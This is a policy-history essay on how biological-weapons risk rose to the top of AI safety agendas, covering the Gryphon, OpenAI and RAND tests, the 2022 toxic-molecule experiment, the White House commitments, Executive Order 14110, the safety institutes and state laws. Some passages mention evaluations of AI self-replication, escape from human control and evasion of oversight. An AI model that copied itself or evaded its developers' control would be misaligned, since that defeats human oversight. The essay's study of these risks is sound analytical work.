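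*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* cites Esvelt in support of an estimate that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and materials. It treats the number as reassuring, whereas Esvelt presented it as a warning. Jefferson and colleagues wrote mainly about amateurs and outsiders, and Esvelt about trained scientists. Both could be right, because most people may be unable to make a virus while 30,000 who can is still far too many. The two sides disagree about how quickly the skilled group grows as methods become routine.

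Sandberg and Nelson's *Who Should We Fear More: Biohackers, Disgruntled Postdocs, or Bad Governments?* (2020) treated an attack as a chain of steps, from a malicious intention to the release of a living organism, and assumed that an attacker must succeed at every step. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack has five independent steps, each with a 1 in 2 chance of success. The chance of completing the chain is then 1 in 32, or about 3%, and a tool that makes one step certain doubles it to about 6%. If one of the other steps is laboratory work at which a novice succeeds once in a hundred tries, the same tool raises the overall chance only from 1 in 1,600 to 1 in 800.

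The hardest step therefore sets the limit, as Jefferson and colleagues would expect. But Sandberg and Nelson also found that when the number of steps falls, weak attackers can quickly overtake strong ones as the most likely source of an attack, because there are so many more of them. That supports Esvelt's concern about techniques becoming routine. A model of this kind cannot measure how hard each step is. Researchers later tried to find that out in trials with language models.

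### Forty thousand molecules in six hours

*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) described the first widely noticed experiment on AI and such weapons, which concerned chemistry. Filippa Lentzos had also co-written the 2014 paper on tacit knowledge. Her co-authors on the 2022 paper included scientists at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company whose software proposes new drug molecules and normally avoids those it predicts to be toxic. A Swiss government laboratory that works on protection against chemical and biological weapons had invited the company to speak about the misuse of such tools, a question the company's scientists said they had never considered.

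To prepare, they set the software to search for toxic molecules instead. In less than six hours, it listed about 40,000 molecules that scored above the chosen threshold. The list included known nerve agents that had not been in the training data and new molecules that the software predicted to be even more toxic.

The experiment showed that a commercial drug-discovery model could easily be repurposed for harm, and that its makers could work on it for years without noticing the risk. It did not show that the molecules would work, because the company made none of them and the toxicity scores were only predictions, which can be wrong, especially for molecules unlike those a model has learned from. Moreover, a shortage of designs is not usually what prevents chemical attacks. Aum, for example, used sarin, which German chemists had discovered in the 1930s.

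The result is also weak evidence of what a novice could do with a chatbot. Professionals ran the experiment on specialised software they had built, so it is closer to the concern about biological design tools than to the one about language models. The experiment dealt with toxic chemicals, which do not spread from person to person as some pathogens do.

These distinctions are easy to miss. In September 2026 MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* ("The day AI gives rise to biological weapons") put the "40,000 toxic molecules" in its headline, although the experiment that generated the molecules was about chemical weapons, and nobody has established how many of them are toxic.

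### Which scenarios came first

Biological weapons were not the default worry about language models before 2023. This is consistent across what was published from 2018 to 2021 by the companies and some of the individuals who later put biological weapons at the top of their lists of risks. They may have kept some fears out of print, perhaps to avoid giving anyone ideas, but they were generally willing to name attacks and described hacking, assassination by robot and propaganda in some detail.

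By 2025 the order had changed. The misuse section of *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter on AI safety, covers biological risk first, then cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and attacks on AI systems themselves. The chapter has no separate heading for disinformation, the main reason for holding back GPT-2, but it mentions disinformation as an example of misuse and discusses the erosion of public knowledge among systemic risks.

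Cyberattacks persisted from the 2018 list, but few company policies name manipulation, and biological weapons became the most common entry even though the 2018 list did not include them. This is hard to reconcile with any account in which the earliest scenarios simply persisted. If path dependence explains today's agenda, it must have begun after the first documents on AI misuse.

The shift toward biology partly fits the severity explanation, because a model that can answer technical questions gives more reason to worry about laboratory advice than GPT-2 did. It also fits the advocacy and funding explanation, because a community already feared engineered pandemics and some of its members knew the people who ran the AI companies. Improving models could explain the timing, but they were also getting better at writing propaganda and phishing messages, so their progress alone does not explain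 why biology overtook the older worries.

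## How biological weapons came to the front in 2023

Concern about biological weapons overtook the older worries in about nine months. In February 2023 a small consultancy began testing what language models knew about biological weapons. On 30 October President Biden signed an order requiring companies to report any tests of whether their models made such weapons easier to obtain. Dated documents record most of the steps in between, so readers can trace who tested what, who told whom, and which phrases later authors reused.

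### The first tests

The consultancy was Gryphon Scientific, led by Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector. Casagrande explained in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande* (2023), prepared for a Senate forum that December, that Anthropic had approached Gryphon first. Gryphon's staff wrote several dozen questions about the knowledge needed at each stage of making and using a biological weapon. Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so the testers asked each question at least ten times. The models got almost every question right at least some of the time, and some critical ones nearly always, but they also made mistakes and invented answers.

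Gryphon then tested versions that simulated models from several months or a year before, asking more than a dozen of its questions 10,000 times. These versions did significantly worse. Casagrande concluded that the same study would probably have found little risk a year earlier, and that a year later, models able to give real help might already be on the market.

All of this work measured what the models knew. Nobody had yet run a large comparison between people with a model and people with only a search engine, and Casagrande still listed the lack of one as a major shortcoming in December, five weeks after the President signed the order.

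OpenAI was doing similar work. It began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, the month GPT-4 finished training, although the weapons specialists may have joined later. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, published with the model in March 2023, lists twelve risks, with weapons fifth after invented facts, harmful content, bias and disinformation. Testers put the same questions about nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons to GPT-4 and to search engines, and found that GPT-4 sometimes saved several hours of research with no loss of accuracy. They thought it would most help people without scientific training. But many answers were too vague to use, longer answers contained more errors, and the testers could not get the model to design new biochemical substances.

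OpenAI also arranged a test for loss of control. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose testing team later became METR, checked whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources on its own, and concluded that it probably could not yet. So at the start of the year, both weapons and self-replication had been through early tests, and neither had been found to pose an immediate danger.

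OpenAI chose its subjects by considering problems seen in earlier models and areas where users had shown interest, starting from a guess about which risks were highest. It warned that its way of finding experts probably favoured dangers "top of mind in academic communities and at AI firms". In their 2023 documents, companies rarely came this close to admitting that their list of risks depended on whom they asked.

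Outside the company, the weapons results caused little alarm at first. For *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Gaulkin (2023) interviewed Lauren Kahn, a security researcher who had tested the model for about ten hours and "didn't think it was that scary". Kahn had mostly tested disinformation, hacking and the poisoning of military data, so her impression is weak evidence about biology. Yong-Bee Lim of the Council on Strategic Risks, who knew the field, noted that the model did not seem to supply the scientific steps that come after obtaining the materials. John Burden, a Cambridge researcher who had signed that month's open letter calling for a pause in AI development, doubted that research was the biggest obstacle to such weapons. He was more worried that a state might use specialised AI to find new compounds.

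Jason Matheny, head of RAND, which later contributed to the executive order, had already raised similar concerns in Senate testimony on 8 March. In May Biden and Vice President Harris met the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the companies asked for a follow-up meeting about cybersecurity. Later that month company leaders signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In June Soice and colleagues at MIT described a classroom exercise with chatbots that provided an easily retold example of the worry about novices.

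### Six days in July

On 21 July, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI announced voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised testing against "the most significant sources of AI risks, such as biosecurity and cybersecurity", according to the White House fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Broader effects on society came later in the same sentence.

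The full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), names five areas that red teams must give significant attention: biological, chemical and radiological risks; hacking; the use of tools and control of physical systems; self-replication; and societal risks such as bias. All five have a counterpart among the twelve risks in OpenAI's system card. The overlap is unlikely to be a coincidence, because two of the five, tools and self-replication, were unusual concerns in early 2023. Seven of OpenAI's twelve risks have no entry of their own in the White House list, including disinformation, which was OpenAI's main reason for holding back GPT-2 four years earlier. The companies promised watermarks or similar labels for AI-generated images and sound, but not for text.

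On the following Tuesday Dario Amodei, by then Anthropic's chief executive, testified before a Senate subcommittee. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei* (Amodei, 2023) grouped risks by time frame. The short-term ones, such as bias, privacy and misinformation, were already in the news, and Congress had proposals to address them. The long-term ones included a threat to all of humanity. He asked the senators to focus on the two to three years in between, when AI might become good enough at science that people could misuse it to cause large-scale destruction, "particularly in the domain of biology".

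He said that models of the day could supply some of the hard-to-find knowledge behind a biological attack, "but incompletely and unreliably". If progress continued at the same rate, he saw a substantial risk that newer models would "fill in all the missing pieces" within two to three years, unless companies and governments put safeguards in place. He also warned that safeguards at responsible companies would not stop someone who stole a model or adapted a powerful open one.

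Amodei wanted biology, cyber and radiological misuse to have "top priority in testing", and wrote that tests "could also cover" bias, misinformation, privacy and child safety. His reason was the mix of imminence and severity, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023) reports that he used almost the same words aloud. Company frameworks mostly lack such an explicit ranking, and this one supports the severity explanation. However, the claim of imminence came from Anthropic's own projection. Amodei's second argument has little to do with the size of the biological danger. He argued that long-term risks are too abstract for policymakers to tackle directly, so more imminent ones can "serve as practice for them".

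TRT World's *US senators alarmed over bioweapons risk by AI* (2023) reported that both Democratic and Republican senators responded to the testimony with alarm about a biological attack.

Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), published the next day, gave a little more detail about the evidence. Over six months, biosecurity experts had spent more than 150 hours with a version of the company's model that lacked the public product's monitoring. In most of the areas they studied, the model only occasionally gave accurate, detailed answers at an expert's level, but in some areas it did so often. Larger models did better. Anthropic judged the advantage over the internet "likely small today, but growing relatively fast", and put the danger two to three years away "rather than five or more". It also found that output filters and changes in training made harmful answers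 meaningfully rarer or harder to obtain.

Anthropic described biology as a test project for a method it meant to use on other subjects. It also wrote that it had been "pleased to advocate for" the White House commitments, which included the promise to test for biological risk that it and other companies signed. This is the clearest evidence of advocacy in the July documents. But Anthropic does not claim to have drafted the commitments, and the White House may have needed little persuading.

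Amodei's testimony, the company's post and Casagrande's later statement all draw on one project, so by the end of the week an attentive official could have counted one warning as several. Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* (2023) confirms that Anthropic hired Gryphon for the 150 hours of testing. Amodei told the senators that officials and private research institutes had already received briefings on the project, that all of them "found our results disquieting", and that any senator could have a briefing too. Anthropic kept the details secret so as not to help an attacker. That was a sensible precaution, but it meant that none of these audiences could easily check the results and outside specialists had nothing to examine.

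Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024) describes Casagrande entering the White House grounds for his own briefing with a black box a little bigger than a Rubik's Cube. It held a dozen test tubes with ingredients that could cause a pandemic "if assembled correctly", and a chatbot had supplied the recipe. It is unclear whether the briefing came before or after the July commitments, so it cannot safely be credited for either the commitments or the order. The briefing was far more persuasive than a table of scores, but it left open the question Jefferson and colleagues had raised in 2014, whether somebody without years of laboratory practice could assemble the ingredients.

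### From the commitments to the executive order

Eight more companies, including Cohere and NVIDIA, joined the commitments on 12 September. Their version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), repeats the entry on biological, chemical and radiological risks but commits companies to considering the listed risks only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". Cohere later left biological weapons out of its framework, which that wording allows.

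A week later Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework. It set out "AI safety levels" modelled loosely on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. A model would reach the third level if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines or textbooks, or if it showed a low level of autonomy. This rule could delay a product, and it used a comparison that Amodei had made to the Senate in July, when he described dangerous knowledge that people could not find "on Google or in textbooks".

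The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), signed on 30 October, made much of the July list legally binding. Until the government wrote its own testing guidance, companies building the most powerful models had to report the results of any red teaming in four areas. The wording of this requirement can be traced back to March.

| Subject | OpenAI system card, March | White House commitments, July | White House order, interim reporting rule, October |
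|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Information for people seeking to "develop, acquire, or disperse" nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons | "lower barriers to entry for weapons development, design, acquisition, or use" | "lowering the barrier to entry for the development, acquisition, and use" of biological weapons |
| Hacking | "Vulnerability discovery and exploitation" | "vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use" | "discovery of software vulnerabilities and development of associated exploits" |
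| Tools | "Interactions with other systems" | "system interaction and tool use" | "use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events" |
| Self-replication | "autonomously replicate" | "self-replicate" | "self-replication or propagation" |
| Society | "Harms of representation, allocation, and quality of service" | "bias and discrimination" | No entry |

The October rule keeps four of the five July areas, in the same order, and drops the fifth. It also narrows the first area, leaving out chemical and radiological weapons and referring only to biological weapons in the hands of "non-state actors".

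Other parts of the order cover more risks. It defines a "dual-use foundation model" as a large general-purpose model that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, and gives three examples: "lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to make or obtain CBRN weapons, powerful automated hacking, and escaping human control through deception. A model counts even if its developer has added safeguards, because users might remove them. The order also has long passages on discrimination, workers, consumers and privacy. Biden's policy still covered risks to society, but they had dropped out of what developers had to report about their tests, and the most advanced laboratories would have to prepare for those reports.

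The order's reporting duty initially applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but the threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences was a thousand times lower, at 10²³. The lower threshold was for biological design tools, so the order covered misuse by experts as well as by amateurs using chatbots.

Other provisions went beyond AI models. The order called for a National Academies study of AI and biosecurity, and for a framework to encourage companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders and customers. Agencies that fund life-science research were to require their grantees to buy from sellers that followed the framework. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, remarked that readers might find such measures surprising in an order about AI, and took them as a sign that the White House saw biological risk as a major concern.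 Biosecurity specialists had wanted better DNA screening since long before chatbots, and AI gave them a new opportunity to ask for it. Screening also works whether a plotter learned what to order from AI or from another source.

The documents make the sequence fairly clear. The companies tested first, the commitments followed, and the executive order came last. The table shows that later texts borrowed from earlier ones, and the same few people and firms appear at each stage. The documents are much weaker evidence of why biological weapons became prominent. The same White House issued the July and October texts, and a hurried drafter may have reused the earlier list for convenience. After three years of COVID-19, officials might have put pandemics first without a visit from Anthropic, and CBRN was a familiar government category long before GPT-4. The dates also cannot show what would have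 happened if Anthropic had chosen a different test project, such as fraud.

Being on the 2023 list of risks was not enough to get a risk into most company frameworks. Self-replication appeared alongside biology in the system card, the commitments and the order, yet most of the company policies that METR compared leave out loss of control.

### Bletchley and its critics

Two days after Biden signed the order, the British government opened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. It had announced that the meeting would cover two kinds of risk from frontier AI: misuse, with biological attacks and cyberattacks as the leading examples, and loss of control. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed the resulting declaration. The declaration named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of particular concern, and disinformation as a risk that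 frontier AI might amplify. It also mentioned fairness, privacy and bias in more general terms.

Just before the summit, more than a hundred organisations and individuals, including Britain's Trades Union Congress and Amnesty International, published an open letter to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak calling the event a missed opportunity. They said it focused on remote, speculative dangers, favoured the companies that built the systems, and shut out people already affected by AI, such as workers dismissed by an algorithm or people profiled by software as criminals or credit risks.

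In their introduction to the summit, the organisers responded to the complaint about scope. They wrote that the focus on frontier AI was not meant to play down misinformation, bias or job losses, which they thought existing international processes and national policies could handle better. This was a reasonable division of labour, since the European Union was finishing an AI law that dealt with discrimination at length. It was less convincing for Britain, where the government had decided in March against new AI legislation for the time being. In response to criticism of the guest list, the government said that it included civil society and academics as well as companies and ministers.

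Harris took the critics' side in a speech in London on the summit's first day, arguing for a longer list of threats. News reports tended to focus on her more quotable line about bioweapons. Semafor, for example, picked out her warning of "AI-formulated bioweapons that could endanger the lives of millions". She went on to say that other threats feel existential to the people they affect, such as an older man who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm, or a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with faked explicit photographs.

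### Specialists who disagreed

Researchers who studied biological weapons raised a different objection. They did not mind the attention to biosecurity, but they doubted the scenario. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, who had interviewed former scientists from the American and Soviet weapons programmes, made the tacit-knowledge argument to Semafor and added that each stage of such a project requires different, highly trained experts. Michael Montague of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security pointed out that virologists could not reliably predict the effect of each new COVID-19 strain, even with scientists all over the world studying the disease, and a terrorist would know far less about an untried pathogen.

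The journalist found that AI researchers who warned about biological weapons rarely mentioned these arguments. That is a fair criticism of much of the 2023 literature, though less so of OpenAI, which notes in its system card that information is only one ingredient and that equipment and materials are often hard to get. Casagrande answered in the same article that the models were improving extremely fast and already had more scientific knowledge than he had expected, but this did not address the point about laboratory skill. An experiment with people could at least show whether the knowledge helped.

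Casagrande reported early results on 6 December at a forum held by Senator Chuck Schumer, titled "Risk, Alignment and Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". RAND, working with Gryphon, had asked teams to plan a biological attack on paper, some with a language model and some with only the internet. Casagrande said the teams with a model did significantly better on the operational side of their plans, but not on the science. He called the finding preliminary because there were few teams. A month later, RAND published a report in which it found no significant difference in how viable the plans were overall.

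He also told the forum that Gryphon had brought together more than twenty biosecurity experts to look for other ways of misusing biology. They identified several, including damage to ecosystems and to the biotechnology industry, and Casagrande hoped that this would keep people from viewing AI safety through "a narrow lens". He meant a fixation on one kind of biological weapon, and his work did not cover harms such as discrimination and fraud.

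By late 2026, the two to three years in Amodei's forecast had passed. The models had improved about as quickly as he expected. eWeek's *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Create Bioweapons* notes that in spring 2025 leading models outscored most human virologists on a test of expert knowledge, and that Anthropic put special security measures in place for Claude Opus 4 that May. In July 2025, almost exactly two years after the hearing, OpenAI began treating its ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology, according to Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025). Both companies acted as a precaution, without establishing that a novice could now succeed, so these steps do not confirm that the models can fill in every missing piece. The absence of an attack does not refute the forecast either, because Amodei had made it conditional on weak safeguards. The government's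 measures proved less durable. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that the White House had removed the entire staff of its pandemic preparedness office, then revived the office when Ebola spread in Africa. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed a letter, published by the Foundation for American Innovation, asking legislators to require screening of DNA orders.

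## How the 2023 list was written into institutes, commitments and laws

Biden's executive order lasted less than fifteen months, but by the time Trump revoked it, other institutions had adopted much of its list of dangers. If they took the list from earlier texts, path dependence explains a good part of today's agenda, but if they reassessed the risks and reached the same answer, the severity of the risks explains it better. Repetition is consistent with both explanations, so shared phrases and what each institution did when it was free to choose differently are more useful evidence.

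### An open list in Seoul

The commitments that sixteen companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 do not name any risk domains, so each company was free to choose which to cover. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces the text. Each company promised a framework "focused on severe risks", with thresholds at which a risk would be "deemed intolerable" and an explanation of how it had set them. A company could have kept this promise with a framework about election manipulation or financial collapse, but nearly all the frameworks that METR later compared cover biological weapons.

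The text did gently steer companies towards focusing on weapons risks. Companies were asked to take advice from their home governments and to align their thresholds with the international agreements those governments had joined. Treaties ban biological and chemical weapons, but no comparable treaty limits mass persuasion.

Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union were more specific the next day. Their statement, reproduced in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), gives two examples of severe risk: a model that could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making or using chemical or biological weapons, and a model that could evade human oversight. It refers to the conventions on both kinds of weapon. It does not mention cyberattacks, which had been a leading example at Bletchley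 Park six months earlier, so the ministers did not simply copy the older list. They also had a longer list available, in the interim scientific report they welcomed in the same statement, which covered jobs, privacy and the environment.

According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the countries hoped to have proposals for shared thresholds ready for the next summit, in France. The Paris summit of February 2025 produced none, and Britain and the United States declined to sign its declaration. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a general shift at these meetings from safety to investment and adoption. Companies therefore continued to define the thresholds themselves.

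In June 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* reported an emerging consensus on three domains: CBRN weapons, advanced cyber threats and advanced autonomous behaviour. The last includes loss of control and the automation of AI research. Its evidence for the consensus was that every member's framework covered at least two of the three domains. All six members had signed the White House commitments in July 2023, so their agreement two years later shows that they had kept to the 2023 list but adds little independent support for it.

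### The institutes and their new names

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 with a broad remit. Its founding paper named four subjects for testing: capabilities that help malicious actors, effects on society, the security of AI systems, and loss of control. The malicious uses included cybercrime and the misuse of biology and chemistry, but also persuasion and large-scale disinformation. The effects on society included bias and discrimination.

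In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's announcement listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle also created a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. These changes removed bias from the institute's priorities and gave crime a place it had not had in the American order. Kyle said the institute's work would not change, which was partly true. Its researchers continued to study loss of control, and later that year they published a very large experiment on political persuasion.

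The American institute began with a less definite list. The Commerce Department set it up to help carry out the executive order, and asked it to develop standards for testing models and authenticating AI-generated content, and to provide facilities where researchers could study "emerging AI risks" and "known impacts". Its focus began to narrow under Biden. In November 2024 the institute and its British counterpart published a joint test of an Anthropic model, covering biology, cyber skills, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. The same month, the American institute convened a task force of government agencies on national security testing, which covered nuclear and radiological, chemical and biological, cyber, infrastructure and conventional military risks.

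Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, complaining that censorship and regulation had been imposed in the name of national security. The department told the center to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It dropped content authentication from the center's tasks and added the examination of foreign models for backdoors and malign influence. The center's first major report on the Chinese company DeepSeek measured, among other things, how often the company's models repeated Communist Party narratives.

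Officials called the biological threat "demonstrable" in mid-2025, although nobody had shown that a chatbot could enable a novice to make a weapon. They may have meant that testers could demonstrate the relevant knowledge in a model. The new leadership presented biosecurity as the practical alternative to its predecessors' concerns, although it had been among the main ones.

### After the order was revoked

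Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day back in office, and three days later told officials to review everything agencies had done under it. The change of government is the best available test of what kept the list in use, because the new administration wanted to be seen to reject the old one's approach. In Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety.

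The categories still appeared in the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which warned that the most powerful systems might soon pose new national security risks, such as cyberattacks and the development of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. The plan also told the government's standards agency to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk.

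If habit alone had preserved the list, bias should have been at least as likely to stay on it as biological weapons, because federal guidance on AI had dealt with discrimination since before the release of GPT-4. Instead, the new administration kept the national security threats and removed those it associated with its political opponents. That selection fits the severity explanation, since a pandemic could kill far more people than a biased hiring tool. It also fits the legibility explanation. Departments already had officials, budgets and laws for weapons of mass destruction, so a government could keep the subject without keeping anything that looked like Biden's AI policy.

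The legal duties did not survive as well as the categories. Companies no longer had to report their test results to the government under the executive order, and Biden's framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA also lapsed. The biosecurity newsletter *Five Things* (2026) noted in June that Trump had revoked the framework without publishing a replacement, so screening was voluntary and many suppliers did not do it. The government thus kept biological weapons on its list of dangers but dropped a measure that would make them harder to obtain. Naming a danger in a remit takes little effort, and companies were already paying for many of the tests.

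In mid-2026 the administration wrote its first rules for the release of frontier models and left biology out. An earlier issue of *Five Things* (2026) describes a draft order under which companies could voluntarily give the government a model 90 days before release. Trump called off the signing in late May because he disliked parts of the draft. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the version he signed on 2 June was nearly identical, except that the review period was at most 30 days. The signed version, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), directs agencies to build a classified benchmark for "advanced cyber capabilities" and has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models are advanced enough to count as "covered". It also rules out using this part of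 the order to create a mandatory licence.

The timing supports the severity explanation for cyberattacks. In May, as *Five Things* also reported, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in over 1,000 open-source projects in one month. Officials had strong new evidence of this danger and wrote an order about it. Path dependence explains the order less well, because biology, the most established entry on the list, was missing. But the government had added a separate procedure for cyber without canceling the Commerce Department's biological testing, so it had not decided that biology no longer mattered.

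The administration's next step was a procedural accord, which Trump published on 29 September and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Such audits check whether a company follows its own policies, so they can reinforce whichever list of threats those policies contain.

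### What the legal texts cover

The European Union, California and New York addressed harms from frontier models in binding law or official guidance in 2025. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious bills that were before Congress in December 2026.

| Text | Harms or capabilities covered | Who decides when a model is too dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | CBRN "attacks or accidents"; people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model"; "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks"; "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" | Each company, using measurable risk tiers |
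| California's SB 53, September 2025 | "Expert-level assistance" with a CBRN weapon; a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft by a model with "no meaningful human oversight"; a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" | Each large company, in a published framework |
| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | "Creation or use" of a CBRN weapon; a serious crime by a model acting with "no meaningful human intervention" | Each large company, but it may not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk |
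| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | "Advanced cyber capabilities" | The director of the National Security Agency |
| FRONTIER Act, revised bill | Catastrophic risk, in the sponsors' summary of the July version | A new regulator in the Commerce Department, with independent verifiers but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, bill | Advanced models that the regulator finds dangerous | The same kind of regulator, which must approve a model before release |
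| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Models that fail government safety standards; the "rate of growth in capabilities"; unintended actions that harm third parties | The commerce secretary, using government evaluators inside companies |

The state laws count only very large harms. California requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. New York's legislature set the thresholds at 100 people or $1 billion. Both casualty thresholds are far below the 1,000 deaths that Britain's risk register treats as catastrophic, but they still exclude harm that builds up through many small decisions.

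The word "cyberattack" also covers different risks in different texts. The concerns in the European code and the June 2026 order include criminals or foreign states using a model as a tool. California's definition covers a cyberattack only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. An attack in which a gang directs each step with a model's help would fall outside that clause, however much damage it did. Counting the texts that mention cyber would miss this difference.

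The European drafters' first list, in November 2024, was longer than the one they adopted, with additional entries for automated AI research and large-scale discrimination. By the third draft, discrimination had moved to a list of risks that companies might consider, and automated AI research had become part of loss of control. Manipulation stayed, although few company frameworks name it. The drafters took comments from hundreds of companies, academics and campaign groups between versions, so they did more than copy an American document. But after eight months of debate, three of their four compulsory entries matched the Frontier Model Forum's consensus.

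The SAFE AI Act would extend the American list to the pace of AI development, and Hashim and colleagues call it the first bill to address that pace directly. It would let the renamed institute require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a set level of human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Company frameworks had covered automated AI research since 2023, and the bill would give the institute legal power over it.

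### Why the categories last

Test sets are one reason institutes keep testing for the same dangers. Once specialists have written a good set of virology questions, running it on the next model takes little work. The ministers in Seoul planned for their institutes to share evaluation datasets, which would spread the initial cost over several countries. In an essay summarised by *Five Things*, Jasper Götting of SecureBio estimates that such evaluations cost tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, compared with millions for a proper laboratory study. He sees them as a way to monitor models between those larger studies. An institute that wants comparable results over time has to keep testing the same subject, and a danger with no test set has no past scores for comparison.

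Testers also have reason to stay with their subject. An institute that employs virologists and hackers can test a new model for biological and hacking risks within days. To study fraud or manipulation, it would have to recruit again, as Britain did when it set up its criminal misuse team. Both governments renamed their institutes but kept the organisations and their agreements for access to models. By May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to government testing as well. The effect is limited, since a minister with a budget can hire different specialists, and both governments did change their institutes' priorities.

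Contractors carry methods from one client to another. Gryphon Scientific worked for Anthropic and RAND, and in 2023 was also a partner of the British taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute. Anthropic and xAI have both used SecureBio's questions. A government can also create a market for particular expertise through its contracts. When the European Commission sought outside help with AI safety in 2025, it divided a contract worth about €9 million into six parts. Four covered the code's compulsory risks, and a firm that wants the next contract will build its expertise around them. The Commission did leave some room for other subjects, since another part covered wider effects on society.

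The strongest evidence of copying comes from documents that repeat or cite earlier ones. In October 2023 the G7 countries used a phrase from the White House commitments, "vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use", in a code of conduct. The same phrase appears in the introduction to the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, which attributes its list of risks to "international approaches". The introduction also repeats the White House's references to lower "barriers to entry" for weapons and to models that "self-replicate". European legislators added disinformation and privacy to a list that came from an agreement between the American government and seven companies.

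Researchers can reinforce the same list without meaning to defend it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) sets out paths to harm for six dangers. Chin chose three of them, CBRN, cyber offence and sudden loss of control, because leading laboratories base their tests on them, and he cites the Frontier Model Forum for this. This is a sensible way to write something laboratories can use, but a later reader who counts the paper as another expert judgment that these are the main dangers would be counting the companies' own choice again. Chin's other three dangers, gradual loss of control, environmental risk and geopolitical risk, do not depend on company practice in this way.

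Laws can turn companies' voluntary practices into the standard by which regulators judge them. California requires large developers to publish a framework, and the provision that METR quotes lets each developer define the thresholds it uses to identify catastrophic risk. Developers must also explain how they take account of "industry-consensus best practices", and the Frontier Model Forum is an obvious place to look for such a consensus. CSIS sees frontier AI regulation converging on the publication of safety frameworks.

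Legislators borrow from each other in the same way. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amendments modelled on California's law. According to ArcaMax, the June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act defined large frontier developers as those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. California's law uses the same term and figure. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* mentions that the draft also included a study of content moderation and a duty to disclose mass layoffs related to AI.

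### Did governments agree independently?

A defender of the list can accept all this and still argue that the governments agreed because they were right. States had banned biological and chemical weapons decades before chatbots became a concern. Officials in London, Brussels and Sacramento did not need a company to tell them that a pandemic or an attack on the power grid would be a disaster. They may have reused a phrase only because lawyers prefer tested wording. The Frontier Model Forum's point that countries generally recognise these dangers supports this argument, because a text that many governments must sign tends to list dangers they all already fear.

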